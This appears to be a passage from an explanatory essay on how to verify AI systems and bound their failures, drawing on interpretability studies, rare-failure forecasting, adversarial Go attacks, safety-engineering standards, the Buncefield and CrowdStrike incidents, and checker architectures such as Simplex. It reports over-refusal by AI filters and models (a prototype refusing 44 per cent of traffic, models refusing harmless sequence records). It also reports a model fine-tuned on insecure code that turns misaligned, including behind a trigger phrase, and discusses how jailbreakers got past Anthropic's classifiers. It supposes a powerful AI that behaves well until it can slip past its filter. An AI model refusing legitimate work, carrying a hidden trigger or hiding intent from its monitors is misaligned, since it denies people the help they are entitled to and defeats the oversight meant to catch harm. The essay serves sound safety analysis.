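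Researchers prompted the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The graph suggested that the model had selected "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" feature, and the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This experiment checked a prediction about a new case, so it is better evidence than a plausible explanation of the original answer.

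The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what went on inside the model. A quarter is impressive for a system that nobody could read at all a few years earlier, but a safety estimate needs much more, because each graph explains only one prompt. For example, knowing how the model found a rhyme for "grab it" doesn't show that it will never give dangerous advice.

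Google DeepMind researchers tested whether features help with a practical safety task in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The task was to detect prompts with harmful intent, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. A sparse autoencoder does for one layer what a crosscoder does for several. The researchers compared detectors built on the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a much simpler detector that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal values.

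The linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on the new kinds of prompt. Detectors that combined several readable features did well on prompts like those in the training data but worse than the probe on the new ones. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority. One set of tasks can't settle the value of the whole method, which may still help researchers explore a model when they don't yet know what to look for. But the comparison measured performance on unfamiliar inputs, which is what matters here.

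The probe's success also shows that a detector can use a model's internal values without anyone understanding how the model works. An engineer could reasonably rely on such a probe after testing it well, but most of the evidence that it works would be test results.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review interpretability research in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, such as a model deceiving its developers. They also list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of using these methods for safety.

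Such false confidence would affect the calculations in the previous section. If a mistaken explanation raised engineers' prior confidence from 50 to 95 per cent, they would require far less testing before approving the system, so they would be less likely to discover the mistake.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Researchers can try to estimate how often a model will do something too rare to show up in ordinary tests, even without a full explanation of the model. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared ways of doing this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024).

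They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular word fragment would be the model's top prediction on a given kind of random input. They chose fragments with true probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model roughly four billion times. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. In that many ordinary tests, most of these outputs would never appear, so a tester might conclude they were impossible.

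One approach was importance sampling. Testers deliberately choose inputs that make the rare output more likely, then correct for having done so. If they make an input 1,000 times more common than normal, they count each occurrence as only a thousandth. In symbols, when p(x) is the normal probability of input x and q(x) is its probability in the test, each occurrence counts as

p(x) / q(x)

The other approach extrapolated from the model's internal values. The researchers ran ordinary inputs, recorded the values just before the output and fitted a simple statistical distribution to them. They then used that distribution to calculate how often the values would be extreme enough to cause the rare output, even if no test input had caused it.

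Both approaches beat ordinary testing, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. If a model misbehaves only when given a secret password, the search may never find it. Extrapolation doesn't need an example of the failure, which is why Wu and Hilton still consider it worth developing. It depends more on the model's internal values than importance sampling does, but its estimates are currently less accurate. Both results come from very small models.

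Jones, Tong and colleagues studied larger models in Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A company may test a model on a few thousand prompts before releasing it to people who will send billions, and the researchers wanted to use the smaller set to predict the worst behaviour in the larger one.

A normal test records only whether each prompt led to a bad answer. Jones and colleagues estimated each prompt's probability of producing one, which might be one in a million for one prompt and one in 10,000 for another. These estimates are useful even when every answer in the test was harmless. They then looked at the riskiest prompts. The highest probability rises with the number of prompts and tends to follow a straight line on a suitable mathematical scale, so the researchers could extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

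Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of causing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of 10,000 would have a chance of about one in 10,000. The real method fits a line to many of the riskiest prompts and uses a more complicated scale.

The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested, and for several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. This extends ordinary testing, but it still depends on future prompts being similar in kind to the tested ones. A determined attacker doesn't send random prompts, and a new group of users may ask about things the test left out.

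### When a narrow task has too many inputs to check

A narrow task can be easier to verify, mostly because it may have fewer possible inputs. If engineers divided the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into 100 steps, each network would have 10 billion combinations to check. A computer that checked a million a second would finish in under three hours. Engineers could then use proofs to cover the values between the steps.

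The number of possible inputs grows very quickly as each input gets larger. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 levels, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 word fragments, so there are about 10^47 possible prompts of ten fragments. No computer could check either set, even for a task as narrow as deciding whether a picture contains a cat or whether a message is spam.

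Go is a narrow task with too many possible inputs to test them all. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, trying to surround territory and each other's stones, and there are about 10^170 legal positions. The fixed rules make it clear who has won, and a program can practise against itself as often as its developers like. Few real tools have as clear a task or are as easy to test.

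KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself and now plays far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. That program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones, although a moderately skilled human would notice it in time. The method also worked against other leading Go programs, and a strong human player learned to use it without a computer's help.

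KataGo's record before the attack was excellent, but almost nobody had played against it the way the attacker did. The same program went from rarely losing to losing nearly every game because its opponent had changed. Tests against ordinary opponents would not have revealed the weakness, and no one understood the network well enough to predict it from the network's internal values.

Once researchers know about a weakness, they can try to train it away. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024):

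- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. A new attacker beat the resulting program in 91 per cent of games.
- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other over several rounds. A new attacker beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games.
- They built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. It lost 78 per cent of its games to a new attacker.

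The defences helped against the original attack. But most of the new attackers won with variations on the same ring, so even the successful training had not taught the programs to handle such rings in general. If developers knew which internal calculation was going wrong, they might fix every variation with a single correction.

The worst harm in these experiments was a lost game. KataGo can only choose a point on a board, so its restricted interface limited the harm from each failure but did not make failure less likely. The same weakness would matter much more in a tool that guards something valuable, especially since attackers would have a reason to look for it.

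### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often make a narrow tool by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on one task. The resulting model may look narrow while still containing almost everything the original model learned.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of a narrow programming task. In each example, a user asked for help with code and received code with a security hole, without any warning. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

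On a set of eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. These included suggestions that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original model almost never gave such answers. A version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026 reported rates as high as 50 per cent in some cases.

The insecure code alone doesn't explain the change. In one comparison, the researchers kept the same kind of code but had the users ask for insecure examples for a computer security class. The model trained on those requests did not become misaligned, and neither did a model trained on secure code. The apparent intention behind the training examples seems to matter, though the experiment doesn't show exactly what the model learned from them.

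In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal without it, so testers who didn't know the phrase could have approved it.

The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary tools. The researchers deliberately used harmful training examples and chose questions likely to reveal a problem, and the effect was weaker in some other models. Most developers would try to keep insecure code out of their training data. But they could include some by accident, and if they tested the finished model only on programming, they would miss the other changes.

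Interpretability research has partly explained the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after this kind of training. They found a feature associated with morally questionable characters in fiction and other text. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely reversed the problem. This explanation is useful, but researchers found it only after others had discovered the behaviour by asking models questions.

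A developer could reduce the consequences by letting such a model output only code, so that fewer people would see its answers on other subjects. The security holes in its code would still reach users. The ACAS Xu networks contain no opinions on other subjects because developers trained them from scratch on one small task. This makes them easier to check than a fine-tuned language model, but training this way works only for tasks that a small network can learn without broader knowledge.

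## Tools whose job is to stop a more powerful system

A filter that screens requests to a powerful AI system has even fewer possible outputs than KataGo, because it can only return "allow" or "block". But if the filter allows a request it should have blocked, the harm is whatever the system then does.

A severity cap therefore does much less for a protective tool than for other narrow tools. A filter must be able to output "allow", since one that could only block would make the AI system useless. "Allow" is also the output that can lead to the largest harm, so removing other outputs doesn't lower the cap. Restricting a filter, for example by letting it refuse a request but not delete the user's account, can limit its wrongful actions but not its failures to act.

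Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems treat these as separate problems. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* says such a system must act when a dangerous condition arises and must not act when there isn't one. Engineers conventionally call a fault "dangerous" if it could stop the system from doing its job, and "safe" if it could not. These names suit a chemical plant, where an unnecessary shutdown mostly wastes money, but they are misleading when a shutdown can itself hurt people.

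### A switch with one job

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulator for major industrial hazards, describes two controls on the petrol level. Staff could monitor the level on a gauge, and an independent switch should have stopped the filling automatically if the petrol rose too high.

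The switch could close the valves on the pipelines and sound an alarm. It did neither because it failed to register the rising petrol, according to IFSEC Global's *Poor maintenance and safety management caused Buncefield fire, report finds*. Just before 6 am, petrol began to spill from vents in the tank's roof, and the vapour exploded. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) put the damage at more than $1.6 billion and called the accident Britain's most costly industrial disaster.

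If the switch had triggered by mistake, the worst result would have been an interrupted petrol delivery. Restricting the switch further, perhaps by disconnecting its alarm, would have made the depot more dangerous. The useful changes were to make the switch more reliable or to limit the damage from an overflow, for example by keeping less petrol on the site.

### The expected harm from failures to act

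Engineers call each occasion on which a protective tool needs to act a demand. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the tool fails to act on such an occasion. The expected harm from these failures is

expected harm per year = D × PFD × S

where D is the number of demands per year, PFD is the probability of failure on demand, and S is the average harm per miss.

Suppose users or the AI system itself attempt something seriously harmful 10 times a year, the filter misses 1 per cent of these attempts, and each miss costs $100 million. The expected harm is

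10 × 0.01 × $100 million = $10 million a year

The filter has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one miss in any given year and about a 63 per cent chance over ten years. Since most years would pass without a miss, its owner could easily come to think it is perfect.

The number of demands depends mostly on the AI system and the people who use it. That leaves two ways to reduce the loss:

- **Make the filter more reliable.** If it missed only 0.1 per cent of attempts, the expected harm would fall to $1 million a year.
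- **Cap the severity of the AI system.** If restrictions on its permissions kept the harm from each miss to $10 million, the expected harm would also fall to $1 million a year, even with the original filter.

The results are equal only if the estimates are right. Suppose the filter misses 10 per cent of attempts, whichever version the owner chose. The expected harm is then $100 million a year without a cap on the AI system and $10 million with the cap. This cap still has to meet the same conditions as any other, and it makes the system less useful. A system that can do $100 million of damage can probably do so because it has access to something valuable, and its owner may have bought it to use that access.

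### The failure bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software. It sorts their protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each allowing a range of failure probabilities. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the ranges, shown here as fractions.

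| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

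The low-demand column applies to functions that have to act at most once a year. Intertek's example is a smoke alarm, which monitors the air all the time but may never have to respond to a fire. The filter in the example above has 10 demands a year, so it belongs in the last column. Even though it is right 99 per cent of the time, it misses one demand every ten years, or about one every 88,000 hours, which is slightly too often for even the lowest level.

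Designers can also work backwards from the accident rate they are willing to accept. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that, for a low-demand function, the allowed probability of failure follows from the demand rate and the tolerable accident rate. If a tank would overflow once every two years without its switch, and the owner will accept one overflow in 1,000 years, the switch can fail on at most one demand in 500, which puts it in SIL 2.

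Low-demand tools need regular tests because otherwise nobody notices a fault until the tool has to act. Suppose a smoke alarm develops a hidden fault once every 20 years on average. If its owner tests it every year and repairs any fault immediately, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months. The alarm is then out of action 2.5 per cent of the time, which is also its chance of failing when a fire starts. With monthly tests, a fault lasts about two weeks and the chance falls to 0.2 per cent, which moves the alarm from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

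These bands are harder to apply to an AI filter. The software company itemis notes in its account of the standard that the numbers apply to random hardware failures. In its view, nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to a fault in the specification or the software, so the standard adds requirements for how developers work. Assessors who use conservative Bayesian inference disagree and do assign probabilities to such faults. But both would accept that a filter's mistakes come from its design and training, not wear. People can test a smoke alarm to check that its siren works, but sending a filter the same harmful request every month shows only that it still recognises that request.

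### What Anthropic's classifiers block, and at what cost

Measurements of real AI filters show that failures to act and wrongful actions are closely connected. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that stop Anthropic's Claude models from giving out information about weapons of mass destruction. The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about which subjects are acceptable. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of harmless and harmful conversations, and the researchers train the filters on these examples. One filter reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as it is being written and stops it partway through if the predicted harm passes a threshold.

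The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Sharma and colleagues put robustness ahead of convenience in their prototype, and its filters refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74 per cent.

The researchers then built a version that dealt only with chemical weapons. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get forbidden answers. The table shows the results, along with figures from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* for a successor.

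| System | Attempts blocked | Refusals of harmless requests | Extra computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude without classifiers | 14% | Baseline | None |
| 2025 classifiers, chemical weapons only | 95.6% | 0.38 percentage points above the baseline | 23.7% |
| 2026 successor | No comparable figure | 0.05% | About 1% |

Claude's training alone stopped 14 per cent of the attempts. Claude would have answered the other 86 per cent, and the classifiers stopped about 95 per cent of those. Refusals rose by about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

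Much of the later saving came from replacing refusals with a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two stages. The first is a linear probe, the simple kind of detector that did well in Google DeepMind's tests. It reads values that Claude has already calculated, so it adds very little computation. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier examines the request and the answer together. The probe can raise many false alarms without much harm, because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing time and the user never sees it.

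The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month of real traffic, so it is good evidence about ordinary users. Failures to act are harder to compare, because Anthropic's announcement includes no block rate for the successor on the 2025 test. The 2025 classifiers blocked 95.6 per cent of the attempts in that test. The resulting miss rate of 4.4 per cent falls numerically within SIL 1, but a different set of attempts could produce a very different rate.

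An average over all users can also hide a high rate of wrongful refusals in one profession. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models screened 844 records of biological sequences, some for toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8 per cent of the toxin records and 37.6 per cent of the harmless ones. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figures were 76.4 and 6.6 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with every record.

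These refusals do not measure how Anthropic's classifiers perform, and the paper warns against counting them as successful detection, since a model may refuse because the subject looks sensitive without having examined the sequence. Still, a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent across all users is a poor guide to what will happen to a biologist who works with sequences every day.

### The CrowdStrike update

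When a tool wrongly refuses a chemistry question, the harm is mild, but a wrongful action by a security program in July 2024 stopped work at hospitals, banks and airlines.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of attack and blocks malicious programs. It has broad permissions for this narrow job, because part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor runs there so that it can see activity across the whole system, stop a malicious program before it does damage, and start early enough to catch attacks that begin during startup.

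CrowdStrike regularly sends descriptions of new attack techniques to the sensor. In February 2024 it introduced a format for these descriptions with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm at first because the early descriptions accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests also accepted anything in that field, so they did not reveal the fault.

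On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a description that required a specific value in field 21. The program that checked descriptions before release assumed the sensor would supply 21 values and approved this one. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported the insurer Parametrix's estimate that the outage disrupted a quarter of the 500 largest US companies and cost them $5.4 billion. Healthcare companies bore $1.94 billion of this, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.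 Parametrix's estimate leaves out Microsoft and every company outside the top 500, so the total loss was probably higher. About 99 per cent of sensors were back online by 29 July.

A hospital can't use a computer that won't start, even though nobody can break into it. Limits on the sensor's own behaviour would have helped, because the harm came from something the sensor did. CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages. If it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates. It has also fixed this fault by adding a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list.

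Because a protective tool's files describe new attacks, staged releases leave the last machines to receive them unprotected for longer. If an attack spreads within hours, the delay that limits the tool's wrongful actions could also cause it to miss the attack. Moving the sensor out of the kernel involves a similar tradeoff. CrowdStrike says Windows still needs significant work before a robust security product can do without a kernel driver. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but it is right that a program with less access would detect less.

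### When someone chooses the inputs

A person who wants a forbidden answer may try many different requests, and a powerful AI system trying to get past a filter could do the same. This makes the filter's average failure rate much less informative than the petrol switch's, because nothing is trying to make the switch fail.

Testers calculate the average as

average failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is the chance that the filter misses one kind of harmful input, and each w is that kind's share of the harmful inputs in the test. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds. The filter always catches 999 of them and always misses the other one. Its average failure rate is 0.1 per cent, which looks excellent. But someone who discovers the missed kind will send nothing else, and against that person the failure rate is 100 per cent. If all 10 demands a year came from such people, the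 expected harm in the earlier example would be

10 × 1 × $100 million = $1 billion a year

which is the same as with no filter. The test result was accurate for the mix of inputs in the test, but the attacker changed the mix. The same thing happened to KataGo.

Someone can get past a filter by trying repeatedly, even if its misses are random. If each independent attempt has a 4.4 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries 16 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A company can watch for users who keep setting off the filter, as Anthropic suggests, but this helps only if the company can recognise the same user across several accounts.

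Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find ways around defences that once worked. In a week-long public test of the 2025 system, participants chose their own inputs, and four eventually got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

An imperfect filter still reduces the number of people who can do harm, because most people won't find a weakness that takes an expert weeks to discover. Getting past the filter once may also not be enough to complete a dangerous project. Sharma and colleagues model such a project as a series of steps, each requiring a detailed answer from the AI system. Based on their most successful tester, they assume a 60 per cent chance of getting that answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent.

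This model is meant as an illustration, and it assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next. But if the same method works for every step, someone who succeeds at the first will probably succeed at all ten. This is why Anthropic's researchers concentrated on universal methods, which work on nearly every question in a subject. An attacker can also pass a working method to people who lack the skill to find one themselves.

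A powerful AI system would be harder for a filter to stop than most people. It might know more about the filter than any user does, and it could try variations much faster. It might also do nothing harmful until it was confident of getting past the filter. Its developers would then see few blocked attempts and might take that as evidence of good behaviour. In that case, they could not estimate D or PFD in the formula from past records, because the system's behaviour would depend on how good the filter was.

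When an opponent chooses the inputs, what matters is the highest chance of failure, p, on any input the opponent could send. Random tests can't establish this maximum, because a weakness may affect only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Engineers need a proof covering every possible input, or a mechanistic understanding good enough to predict where the filter will fail. They have neither for the large neural networks that screen conversations today, and verification programs often fail to prove such properties even for small networks. Engineers have a better chance when the part that makes the decision is simple enough to verify.

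### When blocking by default is worth the cost

Designers can turn some failures to act into wrongful actions by deciding what happens when a tool is uncertain or broken. A tool that screens orders for synthetic DNA might hold every order it can't classify until a person has reviewed it. If the tool crashes, no orders go out, so the laboratory has to wait, but the crash can't release a dangerous sequence.

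Whether this is a good exchange depends on the relative costs. Let q be the chance that an uncertain request is harmful, S the harm if the tool allows a harmful request, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

q × S > (1 − q) × c

which is the same as

q > c / (S + c)

If letting a harmful order through costs $100 million and wrongly delaying a safe one costs $100, the tool should hold any order with more than about a one in a million chance of being harmful. If a wrongful block instead shuts down a hospital's computers and costs $1 million, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent.

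Blocking also has to leave the world in a safe condition. Rausand notes that some equipment is safe only as long as something keeps controlling it. A chemical plant can usually stop until an engineer arrives, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A monitor that cut off an AI system flying an aircraft would need something else ready to take over at once.

Filters do the most practical harm by refusing harmless requests, because there are so many of them. Suppose an AI service handles 100 million harmless exchanges a day. A false refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean 50,000 wrongful refusals a day, and the 44 per cent rate of Anthropic's prototype would mean 44 million. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a defence that refused between 76 and 100 per cent of harmless prompts on one model with one type of input. Such a filter could have an excellent block rate and still be useless. People who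 need answers would probably move to a service with weaker filters or none, where the strict filter couldn't protect anyone.

A second check makes blocking by default less disruptive. In an early version of Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, the first classifier sent about 10 per cent of traffic to the second. Refusing that much traffic would drive users away, but most users won't notice the slight delay from a second check. For rarer and more serious decisions, a person can do the second check, as in the DNA example, if there are few enough cases to examine each one properly.

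Blocking uncertain requests by default does not stop a harmful request that the filter classifies as harmless with high confidence. To prevent this, designers would have to allow only requests from a list that people have already checked. This could work for a machine that accepts a few dozen commands, but most people ask a general AI system questions that are not on any list.

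## Putting a simple, well understood checker around a complex system

The neural networks that screen conversations are too complex for anyone to verify, but designers can limit the harm that such a complex component can do by putting a much simpler one, a checker, between it and the world. The complex component still does the difficult work, and the checker is the only part that engineers have to understand thoroughly.

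### Using an untrusted program safely

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out this approach in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with the task of sorting a list. Bubble sort is a slow method, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that a program carries it out correctly. Suppose they also have a faster program that is too complex to verify. They can use it safely in three steps:

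1. A small, verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any.
2. When the fast program finishes, the component reads through the list once to check that it is in order.
3. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes longer than promised, bubble sort does the job instead.

The user always gets a correctly sorted list. Sha points out that this would be true even if a person did the sorting instead of the fast program. The method works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

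### The Simplex architecture

Many physical tasks have no such test, because nobody can say whether a particular steering command is "correct". Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks something easier, whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. A Simplex system has a complex controller that is normally in charge, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes the architecture as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

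Engineers first work out which states the simple controller can recover from. Yang, Islam and colleagues call this set of states the recoverable region. Take a driverless vehicle heading towards a warehouse wall, with a simple controller that only brakes. If braking reduces its speed by b metres per second every second, a vehicle moving at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The recoverable region is therefore every state in which the distance d to the wall satisfies

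d ≥ v² / (2b)

Every tenth of a second, the complex controller proposes a command. The decision module calculates the position and speed the vehicle would have a tenth of a second later. The module allows the command if that state is in the recoverable region and brakes otherwise.

Suppose b is 5, and the vehicle is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second. The complex controller has gone wrong and keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

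| | First command | Second command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed afterwards | 10.2 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| Distance left afterwards | 10.99 m | 9.96 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 10.40 m | 10.82 m |
| Decision | Allow | Brake instead |

The vehicle brakes from 10.2 metres per second with 10.99 metres left, so it stops about 0.6 metres from the wall. No fault in the complex controller could make it hit the wall, because the vehicle starts in the recoverable region, where the brakes can still stop it in time, and every permitted command keeps it there.

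The guarantee holds only if the braking formula is right. On a wet floor, b might be only 4. The vehicle would then need 13 metres to stop and would hit the wall, even though the decision module worked correctly. The formula also assumes that the distance sensor is accurate and that nothing pulls out in front of the vehicle.

Sha adds three conditions for the software. Faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the decision module or the simple controller. The simple controller must also run in time and keep working despite any fault that engineers have assumed could happen.

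Finding the recoverable region is a large part of the work for complicated machines. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that proves the simple controller will never let the system cross from safe states into unsafe ones. The method automatically derives the switching rule from this function. In tests on a simulated local power grid run by a neural network, it kept the grid safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network.

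Sha's example from ordinary service is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller uses sophisticated software that was new with the aircraft. A secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years by 2008. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

### Why two failure probabilities don't simply multiply

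If a complex component and its backup each fail on one demand in 1,000, the chance that both fail on the same demand is one in a million only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one doesn't make a failure of the other any more likely.

Engineers had proposed writing several versions of a program separately, running them together and taking a majority vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random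 cases and compared the results with those of a program they had checked extensively.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answers more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

In one pair of programs, the one from the University of Virginia failed 323 times and the one from the University of California failed 936 times, including every case on which the Virginia program failed. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case.

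The students had made some of the same mistakes. A program could test whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

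Some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program fails on one input in 1,000, so multiplying gives one in a million. But both fail on 1 per cent × 10 per cent × 10 per cent of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. In general,

P(both fail) = pA × pB + covariance

where pA and pB are the two failure probabilities, and the covariance measures how far the same inputs are difficult for both programs. Engineers rarely know its value. NASA's Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

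The experiment was limited because the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of the voting method criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. Knight and Leveson claimed only that separate versions may be less reliable together than the simple calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

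Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the method now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. Versions from one model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students, since they all come from the same training. Two AI filters trained on similar data may well share mistakes too.

### Multiplying when one component may be perfect

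Two components can still support a much stronger claim than either could alone if one is simple enough that it may have no faults. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system does much less and doesn't depend on software.

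Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex component A and a simple component B, where the system fails only if both do. They write pA for A's probability of failure on demand. For B they use the probability of imperfection, pB, which is the chance that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail. The argument takes three steps:

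1. B can fail only if it is imperfect. So whenever the system fails, A has failed and B is imperfect, which gives P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
2. B either has a fault or doesn't, whichever demand comes next. If assessors already know pA, learning that B is imperfect tells them nothing more about whether A will fail on that demand.
3. The two events are therefore independent, and the probabilities can be multiplied:

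P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

Hard inputs don't invalidate this calculation, because a perfect B handles those too. The bound is conservative because it assumes an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The remaining worry is a mistake that affects both components, such as a safety requirement that is itself wrong. Littlewood and Rushby let C stand for the probability of such a mistake and assume that it would make the system fail every time:

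P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest that one in 1,000 for pA, one in 100 for pB and one in 100,000 for C would be plausible for a well-designed system. These give about one failure in 50,000 demands, which is within the strictest band of IEC 61508, and half of that comes from C. Improving both pA and pB to one in 10,000 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. British assessors commonly reject claims below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, because some doubt about its requirements always remains.

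Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and doubts about one can affect the other. If A fails in testing, assessors may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements and that B's developers did too. Littlewood and Rushby describe a later method that avoids this difficulty by multiplying the limits claimed for pA and pB and adding the doubts about each claim. If assessors are 95 per cent sure that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that pB is too, they can be 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million.

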